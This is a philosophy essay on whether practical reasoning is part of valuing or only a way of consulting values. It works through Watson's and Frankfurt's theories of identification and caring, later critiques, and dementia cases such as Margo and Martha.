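# Is practical reasoning part of having values, or only a way of consulting them?

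## What it is to hold a value, and what reasoning could have to do with it

People value only some of the things they want. Philosophers of agency disagree about what distinguishes valuing something from only wanting it. Much of the disagreement concerns practical reasoning, which is thinking that aims to settle what to do or pursue. On the *consulting view*, a person's values exist independently of such reasoning, which only helps her find out what they are and apply them. On the *constitutive view*, being able to reason about an attitude (to assess, defend or revise it) is part of what makes it a value.

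Consider a woman whose younger brother has had severe epilepsy since he was a boy. She spends three evenings a week at his flat, sorts his tablets, argues with his landlord, and some years ago passed up a better job in another city. She is cheerful when he has a good month and can't concentrate when he doesn't answer the phone. She has never asked herself why she does any of this, and if a colleague asked, she would probably say "he's my brother" and find the question odd.

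Most people would say that she values her brother, and so would most philosophers on either side, but the philosophers disagree about why. Her feelings, attention and effort may be enough on their own, in which case reasoning could only tell her what was already there. Or they may amount to a value only because she could take up her colleague's question, hear an objection, and either stand by what she does or think again.

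### Wanting, judging good and valuing

Wanting is the broadest of the three attitudes. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) uses the word for virtually any motive that can explain an intentional act. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Watson insists that neither person sees even a small good in the act that larger considerations then outweigh. The mother wants to drown her child, but she neither values doing so nor judges it good, and she gives it no positive weight when she ranks her options.

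A person can also judge something good without valuing it. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) borrows Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of someone who judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable literature but has no emotional or practical investment in them. There is nothing wrong with this, because valuing takes feeling and time, which limits how many things a person can value but not how many they can judge good. Watson conflated valuing with judging good in his 1975 paper. He acknowledged this in 1987, on the ground that people are not always moved by what they judge good.

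Valuing something, then, means holding it as a value, not merely wanting it or judging it good. Samuel Scheffler, whose account Kubala sets out and partly disputes, gives four conditions for valuing a thing for its own sake. The person believes that the thing is good or worthy, is liable to a range of emotions depending on how it fares, experiences those emotions as merited, and tends to treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. The sister plainly meets the last three. Her reactions resemble those of loving parents in Elizabeth Anderson's account, which *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* discusses. Such parents feel pride when their children achieve something and alarm when they are in danger.

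It is less clear whether she also needs the belief, and Kubala thinks that nobody does. His example is Rafael, who regards professional sport as worthless because the players earn too much for what they contribute, the rivalries are artificial and sometimes violent, and the spectators are wasting their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He isn't ashamed of any of this, but he still says that following football isn't a worthy pursuit. Kubala accepts that Rafael may value only the buzz of the tournament, which we could test by seeing whether he keeps watching after it ends. The only evidence that Rafael unconsciously believes in football's worth, as a critic might claim, would be the emotions and habits that the belief was supposed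 to explain.

Rafael is an invented character, and readers who find him confused won't learn much from him. If the case works, it defeats one quick argument for the constitutive view: valuing something involves judging it worthwhile, and that judgement has reasons behind it. It doesn't refute the view itself, because Rafael is an articulate adult who can assess his interest in football, even though he has declined to approve of it.

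The distinction between valuing and wanting is less sharp. On a wet evening the sister may have no desire to cross town again, yet still value her brother. But if she never felt any inclination to help him, in any circumstances, that would count against her valuing him at all, as Watson says of evaluations in general. So a person can value something without presently desiring it, but hardly without any disposition to be moved by it.

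A case in Watson's paper raises a harder problem about the sister who let a job go to stay near her brother. Some desires sound like values but come only from upbringing. Watson imagines a man who is reluctant to move away from his family and feels compunction at the thought, though his reluctance rests only on training and no current judgement of his supports it. Watson denies that this man values staying. The problem is to explain how the sister differs from him, if she does. A defender of the constitutive view will look to what she would say and do if she reflected on her choice. A defender of the consulting view will look to her caring, the lasting pattern of emotions, desires and attention that centres on her brother, and will point out that a trained reluctance to leave can exist without that pattern. Jeffrey Seidman even holds that "valuing just is caring", a line Packard quotes with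 approval in *Marginal Agents*.

### The jobs that practical reasoning does

In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) define practical reason as the general human capacity to settle what to do by reflecting on it. People do at least four different things when they use this capacity.

The most familiar kind of practical reasoning is finding means to an end. Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who is going to Paris in two weeks. He rules out the cheapest airline because he thinks it will rip him off, sees that he must book the next cheapest now, and books it. Another kind is weighing, which Kauppinen's other example illustrates. Someone has received a book advance and would like a new guitar, but their family needs a car. The money won't cover both, and they put family first.

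Often an end is too vague to pursue until someone makes it definite. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, quotes the moral philosopher Bernard Williams on deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, given that one wants entertainment. The sister faces a weightier question of this kind, because looking after her brother might mean doing things for him or helping him to manage without her, and she would spend her evenings quite differently in each case.

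Finally, a person can question an end by asking whether to go on pursuing it at all. When she asks whether to stand by her own motives and ends, she is engaged in reflective reasoning. This requires more than keeping her plans consistent, as another of Kauppinen's examples shows. A man intends to get his uncle's money and believes that he will get it only by killing him. On a common account of rationality, he must not have that intention and that belief without also intending the killing. But he can restore consistency by planning the murder, giving up the money or changing his mind about the facts, and the requirement does not determine which he should do. Someone who could only check her plans for consistency could not yet question an end, because she would also need some way of telling which of her attitudes to give up.

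Philosophers disagree about how much of this reason can really do. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Elijah Millgram's doctoral dissertation, attacks a position that he describes as widely held: that all practical reasoning is about means, so that nobody can ultimately reason about what to want in the first place. Watson explains what is at stake with some elementary decision theory. An agent gives each possible outcome $s$ a value $V(s)$, estimates how probable each outcome is if she performs an action $a$, and works out the expected desirability of the action:

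$$D(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s)$$

Suppose the sister assigns a value of 10 to her brother's safety and 2 to having the better job. She thinks he has a 0.9 chance of staying safe if she stays and 0.6 if she moves. Staying then scores 9 and moving scores 8 (0.6 × 10, plus 2 for the job). On the view Watson calls Humean, after David Hume, reason supplies the probabilities and the arithmetic, while the 10 and the 2 come from somewhere else. On the view he calls Platonic, the rational part of the soul also sets the 10 and the 2.

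The consulting view corresponds only loosely to the Humean picture, as does the constitutive view to the Platonic one. Someone could agree with Hume that reasoning always starts from ends a person already has, and still hold that an attitude is a value only if its holder can examine it in light of her other ends.

### Five claims about reasoning and values

"Values depend on practical reasoning" can mean several things, and arguments in this area often establish one of them and then treat another as settled. There are five claims to keep apart:

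- (a) Without practical reasoning, a value would not arise.
- (b) Without practical reasoning, an attitude would not count as a value at all.
- (c) Without practical reasoning, a person could not keep her several values in order.
- (d) Without practical reasoning, she could not know what she values.
- (e) Without practical reasoning, she could not act on what she values.

The sister's attachment to her brother began in childhood, and no train of thought produced it, so (a) looks false as a general claim, though it may hold of some values. Watson observes that people often form values about courses of action they had no previous desire for, by asking which course is most worth pursuing. Claim (c) concerns evenings when her brother and her own children both need her. Williams, in the passage that Hills quotes, says that deliberation can include fitting desires together by putting them in a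 time order and, where they conflict irresolvably, considering which matters most. For (d), she might think seriously about the job in the other city, find that she keeps returning to who would sort the tablets, and so learn something about herself. Claim (e) concerns bus timetables, pharmacies and letters to the landlord.

Defenders of the constitutive view assert (b). Defenders of the consulting view deny it, though they grant that reasoning has the roles described in (d) and (e). Neither side has to take a position on (a). On the constitutive view, a friendship that began by accident can still become a value, but only once the friends are able to reflect on it. On the consulting view, someone who reached a conviction through argument can still hold it as a value when they can no longer argue.

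This affects what counts as evidence for each claim. If a person who couldn't reason would be confused about her priorities, unaware of what she cares about and very bad at getting things done, that supports (c), (d) and (e), but it doesn't show that she would value nothing. It is just as easy to conclude too much against reasoning's role. People form attachments long before they can reason about them, which refutes (a) but not (b).

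### Having a capacity and exercising it

Claim (b) could mean either that a person must have reasoned about an attitude before it counts as a value, or only that she must be able to reason about it. A woman who speaks Portuguese still has that ability while she is asleep, and would have it even if she went years without using it. Similarly, the sister has never reasoned reflectively about caring for her brother, but nothing suggests that she lacks the capacity to do so.

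If (b) required exercising the capacity for practical reasoning, she wouldn't value her brother, and most people would value very little. Few philosophers want to say that. Watson identifies a person's values with what he would, in a cool and honest moment, articulate "as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". But even he concedes that crediting most people with articulate conceptions of the good is something of a fiction, and he settles for aims and principles that they are willing to defend. So most constitutive views require only the capacity. Theorists of self-government divide along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), some hold that a person must actually meet their conditions when she makes up her mind, and others that it is enough if she would meet them in specified circumstances.

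Having the capacity to reason about what to do doesn't guarantee acting on the conclusion, either. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to work on a conference paper. That reader has used the capacity but failed to act on the result. Similarly, the sister could examine her life, conclude that she ought to do less for her brother, and carry on as before. Her failure to change wouldn't show that she was unable to reason about it.

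Reasons-responsiveness, a disposition to act differently when the reasons differ, is weaker than the capacity to reason. The sister would visit her brother less if his seizures stopped and more if a new drug made him confused, quite possibly without deliberating in either case. Emotions can also be responsive to reasons. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that fear is fitting in the face of danger and unfitting towards something one knows to be harmless, although people do not typically form their emotions by deliberating. A consulting theorist can therefore say that the sister's care is intelligent and sensitive to the facts, and still deny that this takes any reasoning.

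The constitutive view is much more plausible if it requires only the capacity for practical reasoning, but it is also harder to test. Nearly every adult who values anything can reason about it, so the two sides will agree about who values what in ordinary cases. They could still disagree about whether the capacity helps make the sister's attitude a value or merely accompanies it, as her ability to read does. Progress requires either an argument about what the capacity contributes or cases in which someone cares but lacks the capacity. Young children and people with dementia are the obvious candidates for such cases.

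### Why autonomy comes into it

A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when her actions express her own point of view, but it is hard to say what that point of view consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy explains why by contrasting a single person with a president who takes orders from an army. The president and the army are separate parties, so anyone can see which is in charge. But when an addict takes a drug she would rather resist, the desire that moves her is her own, so there are not two parties to tell apart. A theorist who thinks she still fails to govern herself has to say which of her attitudes represent her and which merely move her.

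Values are an obvious candidate for what makes a person self-governing, and Watson holds that a person's evaluations make up the standpoint from which she judges the world. Other philosophers have proposed higher-order desires (desires about one's own desires, Harry Frankfurt's early proposal), long-term plans, or the stable network of emotions that makes up caring. If self-government depends on values, the dispute about reasoning applies to it too. On both the consulting and constitutive views, the sister governs herself when she sets off for her brother's flat without thinking about it, but on the constitutive view this is partly because she could have thought about it.

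The inference is harder to make in the other direction. Some theorists hold that self-government requires the ability to evaluate one's motives in light of one's other beliefs and desires, and they worry about people whom indoctrination has left unable to question their own attitudes. If the sister had grown up in a sect that left her unable to question her duty to her brother, these theorists would deny that she governs herself when she looks after him, but showing that she doesn't value him would take a further argument.

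## Frankfurt on wholehearted commitment without reasons

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of the consulting view. He held that a person can commit herself fully to something without having any reason for it, and that her reasons for acting come from such commitments. In his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he argues that practical reason takes its authority from love. By love he means mainly a condition of the will, made up of desires, intentions and commitments, rather than a feeling.

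Frankfurt took over thirty years to reach this position and revised it several times. He repeatedly had difficulty explaining what makes a commitment a person's own if her reasons for it don't.

### The wanton and the two addicts

Frankfurt began with "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Besides wanting things such as a drink or a holiday, people have higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act, such as a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person to act her will. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain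 desire be one's will.

A *wanton* is a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults. He illustrates the difference these volitions make with two men who have the same addiction and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to quit. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he has sided with the desire to abstain, so he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. The other man, a wanton, may have the same two desires, but he has never considered which he wants to win. He acts on whichever is stronger, and neither outcome is a defeat for him because he has no stake in the struggle.

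Frankfurt insists that a wanton may be very good at reasoning. The second addict might work out where to buy the drug, how to pay for it and whether to wait until tomorrow, but he doesn't care whether his desires are worth having. Frankfurt concludes that the essence of a person is her will, not her reason.

Reason is still necessary, because only a creature with rational capacities could become critically aware of its own will. But even in the 1971 essay, Frankfurt requires a person to take a view of her own motives without requiring her to have grounds for it. In a footnote, he allows that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and he puts no restriction on "the kind of basis, if any" that they rest on.

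### The regress of higher-order desires

Watson thought Frankfurt gave higher-order desires an authority he hadn't justified. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, and Frankfurt treats that wish as the addict's own position. But as Watson points out in his introduction to the anthology, the wish is just another of the addict's desires. If he doesn't care about it, he is still a wanton, only at a higher level. A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but it would need support too, and so on without end. Watson concluded that higher-order desires represent a person only if she already identifies with them, so they can't explain what identifying is.

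Frankfurt anticipated this endless series of higher-order desires in 1971, remarking that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from continuing it forever. He proposed that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels at once. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to work, he can properly reply that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise.

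"Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) develops the thought by comparing it with arithmetic. Someone who adds up figures can check the result, and then check that check. But stopping isn't arbitrary once he has no doubt about the answer, since he expects any further check to agree with it. Frankfurt thought that a decision to side with a desire can end the series in the same way, if the person makes it without reservation.

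But a decision is also something that happens in a person's mind. People make decisions under pressure, or in moods they later disown, so we can ask whether a person really endorses a decision, just as we can with a desire. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists the ideas Frankfurt introduced to stop the regress of higher-order desires (decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction) and doubts how far they succeed.

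Satisfaction is the most ingenious of them. Frankfurt introduced it in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), and Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, reconstructs the reasoning. If wholeheartedness were itself an attitude, a belief or a feeling, then it would have to be wholehearted too, and the regress would start again. So Frankfurt makes it an absence. A person is satisfied when she feels no restlessness or resistance, and nothing in her tends to alter her condition. An absence isn't a further item in her mind that might turn out to be alien to her. On this account a person identifies with a desire when two things are true:

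- she has a higher-order desire that endorses it; and
- she is satisfied with that higher-order desire.

The unwilling addict meets both conditions for his desire to abstain if he has no inclination to stop hating his craving. Neither condition requires him to have a reason. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a rival answer to the regress, in which a person's reflection ends only when she has found a reason.

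### Satisfaction and apathy

An absence of resistance can come about in the wrong way, as when a severely depressed man has no tendency to change anything about himself simply because he lacks the energy. Frankfurt saw this problem and, according to Helm, requires that the person also endorse the absence of resistance when she reflects on herself, and so take responsibility for having the desire. Otherwise she would merely be apathetic about it, like a wanton. This requirement rules out the depressed man, but it partly defeats the purpose of appealing to satisfaction, because we can now ask whether the person is satisfied with the endorsement.

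Frankfurt sets a lower standard in the Stanford lectures. He describes identification there as the default condition, so ordinary that people hardly notice it. He says that people consent to their own desires and feelings "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation". Suppose the sister who looks after her epileptic brother still goes to his flat three evenings a week after fifteen years, but only because she has stopped picturing any other life. She wearily accepts her motives, so by this standard they are her own. Few people would say on that basis alone that she values her brother. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a later reappraisal of the theory, interprets Frankfurt as trying to avoid passivity in how people care about things. If that is his aim, it is odd that he allows weary resignation.

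Frankfurt has a fairly good answer. He distinguishes caring about something from simply wanting it, so resignation might make a motive the weary sister's own without making its object important to her. But this answer creates a problem for his earlier account. "The Faintest Passion" explained both caring and identification in terms of satisfaction with an endorsing desire, and if the sister is satisfied but doesn't care, caring must involve something more.

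Helm argues for the same conclusion with other cases. Someone can wholeheartedly want to be moved to help the victims of a distant famine, with no desire pulling the other way, and still not care about them. A father whose child has spurned him may wish he cared less, yet care just as much. Helm thinks emotions supply what is missing, because caring about something largely consists in having fears, hopes, frustrations and desires that consistently fit together around it. The father has this pattern even though he is not wholehearted. The pattern is a state of the whole mind, which is what Frankfurt wanted in order to stop the regress, but it isn't a mere absence.

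### Caring and the limits of the will

Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires was about which motives a person wants to act on. It did not explain how something becomes important to her, a question he took up in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982). He later described a person who cares about something as invested in it, so that she gains when it flourishes and loses when it suffers. The sister is invested in her brother in this sense, since his good months are good for her too.

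Frankfurt came to think that a person's deepest cares limit what she can will. He called this *volitional necessity*. In a 2001 essay on Frankfurt's later work, reprinted in *Self to Self* (2020), Velleman shows how Frankfurt arrived at the idea in stages. He starts with the things a person can't bring herself to do. This inability alone reveals little about her, because a phobia can have the same effect. So Frankfurt adds that she must endorse the motive that holds her back, so that her own will imposes the limit. But if she could withdraw her endorsement whenever she liked, the limit would hardly be essential to her. He therefore adds that she can't help endorsing the motive. The act is unthinkable for her, and so is any serious attempt to make herself willing to do it.

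Suppose a rich uncle offers the sister a lot of money never to speak to her brother again. She can't accept, and she doesn't regard this as a weakness. She also couldn't bring herself to see a therapist who would help her become more flexible about it. By contrast, a man who is too terrified to fly may gladly pay for treatment.

In Frankfurt's view, such necessities make up a person's identity. They differ from person to person, unlike the commands of reason in Kant's ethics, which are the same for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that he considers the experience of being unable to will otherwise the best indication of where someone stands. This reverses the common view that a person governs herself most fully when all her options are open. Frankfurt thinks that someone with no such limits would have no definite character from which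 to choose.

The regress has not quite gone away. As Velleman observes in a footnote, the person presumably has to endorse her inability to change her inability, and then it seems she must endorse that too. Frankfurt could appeal to satisfaction again, but then he would face the problem of apathy.

### The mother who cannot give up her child

Frankfurt's best example for separating commitment from judgement is a mother who deliberates conscientiously about whether to give up her child, concludes that it would be best, and decides to do it. When the moment comes, she can't, though she hasn't found a mistake in her reasoning or learned anything new about the child's prospects.

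The obvious diagnosis is weakness of will. She knows what she ought to do, but an overpowering emotion stops her at the last minute. If that is right, her judgement shows where she stands, and she resembles the unwilling addict, who also fails to do what he thinks best.

Frankfurt rejects this diagnosis because of how the mother may regard her failure. The addict is appalled when his craving overcomes him, whereas she may be "glad to be putting her need for the relationship above what is best" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her deliberation settled which option was best by a certain measure, but not how much that measure mattered to her, and she now refuses to treat it as decisive. On Frankfurt's account, she has discovered something about her will that she had missed in her reasoning.

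So her inability to hand over the child reveals her position only because she endorses that inability. If she had gone home in despair, still wishing she could have done it, Frankfurt would have to say that her attachment had defeated her. An observer who saw only that she couldn't do it would not know whether she endorsed her inability.

Watson examined Frankfurt's position at length in "Volitional Necessities" (2002). Watson's earlier theory, that people's evaluations make up their standpoint, shows where the example is vulnerable. When the mother refuses to regard the measure as decisive, she seems to be making an evaluation. Perhaps she now thinks that keeping her child is worth more than what her first deliberation took into account. In that case she has changed her mind, and her inability to give up the child agrees with her latest judgement. If she still thinks that, all things considered,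 she ought to give up the child, it is harder to see why her gladness should count for more than her judgement.

Frankfurt replies in the same volume that her gladness need not rest on any evaluation. He says that something's importance to a person has causes but may have no reasons behind it. It "may simply be a brute fact" that does not derive from any assessment. Elsewhere in the volume he applies this to himself. He expects that he would go on loving his children and caring how they fared even if he somehow concluded that it was not desirable for him to seek their well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that this discrepancy would not show that he had become alienated from the desire.

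This is hard to deny of parents. Few love their children because they have assessed them favourably, and most would distrust an argument for stopping. It is less convincing for commitments that depend on beliefs. A man who has devoted his life to a political party because he believes it helps the poor would normally expect his commitment to weaken if he learned that it did not help them. If his commitment didn't weaken, we might well suspect that he had never cared about the poor as much as he said. Frankfurt claims only that importance may be a brute fact, so his theory can allow for this man, but it looks most natural when what someone values is a person she loves.

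The mother's case counts against the view that valuing something is the same as judging it best. It counts less strongly against the modest form of the constitutive view, which requires only that a person be *able* to reason about what she values. The mother has this ability and has just used it. Her love survives a contrary judgment, but this doesn't show that she could have loved her child, in the sense that interests Frankfurt, if she had been unable to reach any judgment at all.

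### What is left for reasoning

Frankfurt gives practical reasoning plenty to do, but he thinks it depends on a person's goals. In his view, a fact gives someone a reason to act when it suggests that the act would help her reach one of her goals. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella if she aims to keep dry. But having a goal takes more than having a desire. Frankfurt imagines being suddenly seized by a desire to kill his beloved son. Firing a pistol would satisfy the desire, yet he denies that he has even a weak reason to fire it, because he doesn't identify with the desire and killing his son is not one of his goals.

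Like Frankfurt, Watson gives some desires no weight, such as a mother's urge to drown her child. Watson's reason is that the mother sees no good in the act, while Frankfurt's is that the person has disowned the desire. For Frankfurt, a desire gives a person "a problem" rather than a reason. The problem is whether to accept the desire as a candidate for satisfaction or shut it out, and the person can begin reasoning about what to do only after taking some such stand.

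The sister can then work out how to keep her brother safe, weigh his needs against her children's, and even give up one end for another that matters more to her. But on Frankfurt's view, she can't justify her cares from a position outside all of them. If she set aside everything she cares about and asked why her brother should matter to her, she would have nothing left to argue from.

Frankfurt drops the need for reasons but keeps a need for self-reflection. In the lectures he says that caring, loving and practical reason all depend on our ability to divide our consciousness, so that we can observe a desire and respond to it as well as have it. He still thinks small children and animals are "wantonly unreflective", because they follow whichever impulse is most insistent without caring what sort of creature that makes them. The responses he has in mind "need not be especially thoughtful, or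 even entirely overt", and a person may not be fully aware of them. The sister, who has never asked herself why she looks after her brother, can meet this requirement just by being at ease with her concern for him.

This puts Frankfurt nearer to the constitutive view than his remarks about brute facts suggest. His claim that importance needn't come from assessment would apply equally to a toddler's attachment to her father, yet he doesn't count the toddler as caring in the full sense. Agnieszka Jaworska, who also bases self-government on caring, drops the requirement of self-reflection. If Frankfurt wants to keep it, he has to explain why a stance that needs no grounds, and hardly any thought, makes so large a difference. He answers that a person takes responsibility for a motive by identifying with it, whatever produced it. Because he disregards the motive's origins, critics can object that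 someone could have manipulated the person into both the motive and the stance.

### Whether wholeheartedness is only a wish

Velleman doubts that anyone has the kind of self Frankfurt describes. Frankfurt says that Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrifices his daughter for the sake of his army, destroys himself by betraying one of two loves that equally defined him. On his view, the man Agamemnon had been no longer exists, so his story cannot continue. Velleman answers that the story famously does continue when Agamemnon comes home and his wife murders him, and that this sequel would lose much of its power if the victim were someone else. People survive estrangements and betrayals, even of what they cared about most.

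Frankfurt gives no convincing example of a person who literally ceases to exist through a change of heart, so Velleman asks why readers find the idea attractive. He suspects wishful thinking. Most people love their parents but are also angry with them, and fear the anger might overwhelm the love. They would find it comforting to believe that the love belongs to their essential self and the anger is foreign to it. In 1987 Frankfurt described a rejected desire as "extruded entirely as an outlaw". This sounds to Velleman more like the cause of a well-known neurosis than a cure for inner conflict.

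The neurosis is that of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who desperately loved his father and violently hated him. He insisted that his thoughts of harm befalling his father were foreign to him and expressed no wish. Freud traced the illness to his repression of this hatred, and Velleman concludes that the man should have accepted himself as ambivalent. By trying to be wholehearted, he kept the two emotions apart, so that neither could soften the other.

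Frankfurt had already said in "The Faintest Passion" that wholeheartedness doesn't require freedom from inner opposition, only that the person be resolutely on one side. He could therefore tell the Rat Man to admit his hatred and refuse to act on it, and Velleman accepts that this is different from repressing it. The difference seems smaller in the Stanford lectures, which came after Velleman's criticism. There Frankfurt says that people deal with unacceptable desires through a kind of psychic immune response, possibly without being aware of it, and put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against them. Freud thought something uncomfortably similar had made the Rat Man ill.

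Still, Freud's interpretation of one patient can't establish what is healthy for people in general, though Velleman thinks the moral of the story is common sense. A belief may also be both comforting and true, as he acknowledges, but his suspicion matters because Frankfurt offers so little argument for the belief. The criticism does establish that taking sides is not always an improvement. The sister may resent her brother for the job she gave up, and feel that the resentment is as much hers as the love. If she nevertheless values him, as seems likely, then valuing doesn't require wholeheartedness. This doesn't affect Frankfurt's claim that her brother may be important to her for no reason.

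### Betraying oneself

Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, criticizes a different part of Frankfurt's theory, its account of the authority that commitments have over people. For Frankfurt, a commitment has authority because the person has invested her will in it, whatever the intrinsic worth of its object. Anderson argues that an account confined to what goes on within one person can't explain this authority in cases where someone appears to have betrayed herself.

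Suppose the sister finally takes a job abroad, stops ringing her brother, and feels entirely at peace. An old friend tells her she has betrayed herself. If she still cared about her brother as before, Frankfurt could agree with the friend, because she would be injuring herself as Agamemnon did. But if she no longer cares about him, her will is no longer invested in him, so on Frankfurt's account the old commitment has lost its authority over her. It is then hard to see how she could have betrayed herself, though she may have wronged her brother.

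Anderson looks for the missing authority in social practices, which constrain what people can intelligibly claim about their commitments, and whose norms people continually dispute. The friend could then say that the sister owes an account of what changed, because fifteen years of devotion can't lapse without explanation and still count as the commitment that everyone, including the sister, took it to be. If Anderson is right, part of having a commitment is being answerable to other people for it, which brings reasons back into the theory. Frankfurt could still deny that the sister betrayed anything, since she used to love her brother and now she doesn't. The friend would probably agree that this is true, but still think that the sister had avoided explaining what changed.

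## Caring without reflection in young children and people with dementia

Frankfurt denied that small children care about things in the full sense, because they never take a stand on their own motives. Some philosophers think that small children do care in this sense, and that many people with Alzheimer's disease do too. Their argument grew out of the question of whether doctors should follow a patient's current wishes or her earlier ones if her wishes change after she develops dementia.

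### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up this question in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the case of Margo, a real patient in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She read mystery novels without keeping her place, painted much the same picture again and again, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin then imagines that Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. He asks what her doctors should do if she now caught pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

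Dworkin thinks they should withhold the antibiotics. Margo still has what he calls *experiential interests*, in pleasure, comfort and freedom from pain. But people also have *critical interests*, which depend on their convictions about what makes a life good, such as doing worthwhile work or being close to their children. He holds that forming these takes "a sense of a whole life, a past connected to a future". Margo has lost that sense, so she can't form new critical interests. She still has her earlier ones, and by their standard, living on with dementia makes her life worse.

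Dworkin also argues from autonomy, which he thinks matters because it lets people shape their lives to fit their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so on his view her present wishes lack the authority that autonomy gives, and the decision she made while she was still capable keeps it.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser answered him in 1995 by defending Margo's present interests. She argued that many people take life a day at a time, with no overall plan, and that a healthy person signing such a document may know very little about what dementia will be like for her. Margo enjoys her life, and Dresser objected to ending it for the sake of ideals that no longer mean anything to Margo. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a blunter writer on this side, who calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

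Dworkin never denied that Margo enjoys herself, though. He thinks a person's convictions about how to live matter more than her enjoyment, so a defence based on Margo's pleasures is unlikely to persuade him. He would have more reason to reconsider if some people with dementia still had convictions of their own.

### Valuing without a view of one's whole life

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that some people with dementia can still value things. She accepts most of Dworkin's reasoning but disputes a premise in each of his arguments: that people with dementia can't generate critical interests, and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She thinks critical interests come from what a person values, and that someone can value a thing without any view of their life as a whole.

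She supports this with two marks that distinguish valuing something from merely desiring it. First, a person who values something thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped wanting it. Someone who fancies a biscuit doesn't think he has lost anything if the craving passes, but the woman who looks after her epileptic brother would think something had gone wrong with her if she became indifferent to him. Second, values are connected with self-worth, since people think better or worse of themselves according to whether they live up to their values. Neither mark requires a person to survey her life. For example, a father can be ashamed of snapping at his daughter without considering how it fits with the rest of his life.

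One of Jaworska's cases comes from the psychologist Steven Sabat and concerns a patient who volunteered for medical research. Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, retells it with details of her own and calls the patient Martha. Martha is 75 and has had Alzheimer's disease for five years. She can't name the day, month or year, and she is beginning to lose her way in the day centre she has attended for two years. Yet she regularly takes part in studies of the disease. She says that of course she could have refused, but "if I can help myself and others, I will". She seems particularly satisfied after a session and reacts aggressively when anyone stops her from taking part.

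A passing desire for company or attention wouldn't explain this very well. Martha seems to think that helping is the right thing to do, and she seems satisfied in the way people are when they have lived up to a standard. She doesn't need to remember her career or imagine her old age to have that standard. Jaworska also cites neuroscientific evidence that Alzheimer's disease damages the hippocampus early and severely, and with it the memory of one's own past. A patient may therefore lose the story of her life well before she loses the ability to value things.

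The evidence is thin, consisting of a few remarks and some behaviour that carers observed. A remark about helping others might be only a polite phrase left over from earlier years. Martha's anger when staff turn her away counts against this, because people don't usually get angry over a polite phrase.

*The problem of value change* reports a more general doubt from Jongsma and colleagues. They distinguish preferences, which rest on values a person has developed over time, from wishes, which come and go, and they think people with dementia probably have only wishes. *The problem of value change* replies that this depends on defining values as things a person must develop, reflect on and adjust. That seems right. If reflection is part of the definition, Martha has no values, but Jaworska was disputing that definition.

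Martha does, however, carry out a short and competent piece of means-end reasoning. She has a general aim of helping people, sees the research as a way to pursue it, and knows that she could refuse. Her case is evidence against Dworkin's claim that values require a sense of one's whole life, but it doesn't show that someone could have values with no practical reasoning at all.

### Caring as a structure of emotions

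In *Caring and Internality*, Jaworska (2007) turns from valuing to caring, which she thinks demands less. She takes up Frankfurt's question of which motives are a person's own (philosophers call this *internality*) and answers it without requiring the person to reflect on their motives or evaluate anything.

Hirsch illustrates the idea with Paul, a three-year-old whose parents gave him a hamster called Fluffy a few weeks ago. Paul is overjoyed when Fluffy comes out during the day, and spends hours at the cage. When Fluffy stays in his little house, Paul is sad and asks his mother whether Fluffy is ill. Before the family goes on holiday, he makes his grandmother swear to check every day that Fluffy is still in the cage. He also sometimes asks for sweets in the morning, but an hour later he has forgotten about them.

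Paul worries because Fluffy might come to harm, and he would be relieved to hear that the hamster hadn't. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, in *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, define caring, much as Helm does, by a pattern of emotions like this one, focused on how well the thing fares. But they require more than matching feelings, because someone may be glad when the local team wins and disappointed when it loses even though the team isn't important to him. A person who cares about something is constantly alert for news of it, her feelings about it affect her whole mood, and she remains liable to hope and grief over it for a long time. She also tends to see actions that would help it as things to be done.

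Rafael, who followed football during one summer tournament while insisting it was worthless, might fail this test. Paul might fail it too, after only a few weeks. But the test doesn't require him to have thought about himself.

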